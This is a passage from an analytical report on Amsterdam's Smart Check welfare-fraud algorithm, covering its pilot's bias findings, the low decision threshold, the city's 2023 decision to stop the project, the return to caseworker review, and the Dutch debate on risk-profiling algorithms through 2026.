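The claims about performance are hard to reconcile. The journalists had more detailed evidence for their version because they obtained counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. But Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The journalists and the city could both be right, because 1,600 applications is a small sample: the pilot may have shown a disparity without proving a lasting one. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a 22% gap only about one time in 30.

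### The threshold and the reversal

The pilot had two problems, and only one has a clear explanation. The threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. About half the people in the training data warranted investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how often applicants would.

The effect could be large. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 that an application needs investigating, in a population where about half do. Suppose only 7% of new applications needed investigating and nothing else had changed. The odds would then shrink by a factor of about 13, and the same score would correspond to a chance of about 9%. The city would have been investigating many people who, according to the properly adjusted scores, were unlikely to need investigating.

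Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, and a larger share of those flags would probably have been correct. But nobody tested whether that share would have been higher than the caseworkers'.

A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected, because it counteracted a pattern among people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, and that pattern may have been weaker or absent among ordinary applicants. Overcorrection is a less convincing explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city did not reweight by sex, though a correction for nationality can have side effects on other groups. Chance or differences between the applicants in the two periods could also have contributed. Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause.

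The employees who judged the flags may also have contributed to the disparities in the pilot. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided that the application needed no further investigation, so the pilot's results depended on their judgement as well as on the model. The city already knew that this judgement was subjective. The disparities ran in the same direction as those in the caseworkers' own process, though that could be a coincidence.

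### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate.

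The council examined the evaluation in early 2024, asked for a technical briefing and agreed to the decision on 17 April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but its methodology gives November 2023. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to speak to residents in person.

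Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model failed a requirement that the city be able to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. No statistical test could show that a model meets this requirement, however large the pilot, and caseworkers could not meet it either.

### The return to caseworkers

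Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping it was a decision to return to a biased process. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated. She said the council had always maintained this, but she did not think it was a reason to add a model.

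Berkers and Chen are right that the city should examine its caseworkers as closely as it examined the model. Their point would be a stronger argument for keeping Smart Check if the pilot had gone better. According to the journalists' figures, the model flagged more people, detected problems no better and had the same two biases as the caseworkers, so the city did not give up a demonstrated improvement by returning to the old process. The city's evaluation was more favourable and gave more reason for a further trial at a higher threshold.

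The city planned to study human bias. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the municipality could not rule out bias, because everybody has it. A second employee already checked each decision. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. Random checks would show how often errors occur among people whom nobody suspects, which Smart Check's training data could not.

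Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks, because people who are wrongly investigated usually can't know whether a caseworker would have investigated someone from another group. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description. By June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

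### Developments since 2025

Amsterdam has not revived the model. In March 2025, Bodaar, the policy adviser who supplied the figures on investigations, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register listed the model as out of use when the entry last changed, in September 2025.

In June 2026, as the wider Dutch debate continued, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that governments lack reliable data on who commits fraud and often treat honest mistakes on a form as signs of it. It concludes that such systems will inevitably discriminate, and that better techniques cannot remove the bias.

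Smart Check supports part of this argument. Its label was subjective, its training data came from people already under suspicion, and a careful correction failed to hold in live use. But one pilot with a badly set threshold cannot show that every such model must fail. Under a ban, cities would still have to decide whom to investigate another way. Caseworkers' suspicion can be biased too, and visiting everyone, as Amsterdam did until 2007, spreads the burden equally but imposes it on far more people.

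Human enforcement came under scrutiny again in October 2026. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency separate from the city. The analysis reportedly found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had known of the analysis since December, and the social affairs minister asked for a thorough investigation. The reported disparity concerns fines, not the choice of whom to investigate, so it does not show how Amsterdam's caseworkers behave.

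De Zwart has suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. The city would still have to check whether the model missed people in some groups more often than in others, because those people would go without money they were owed.
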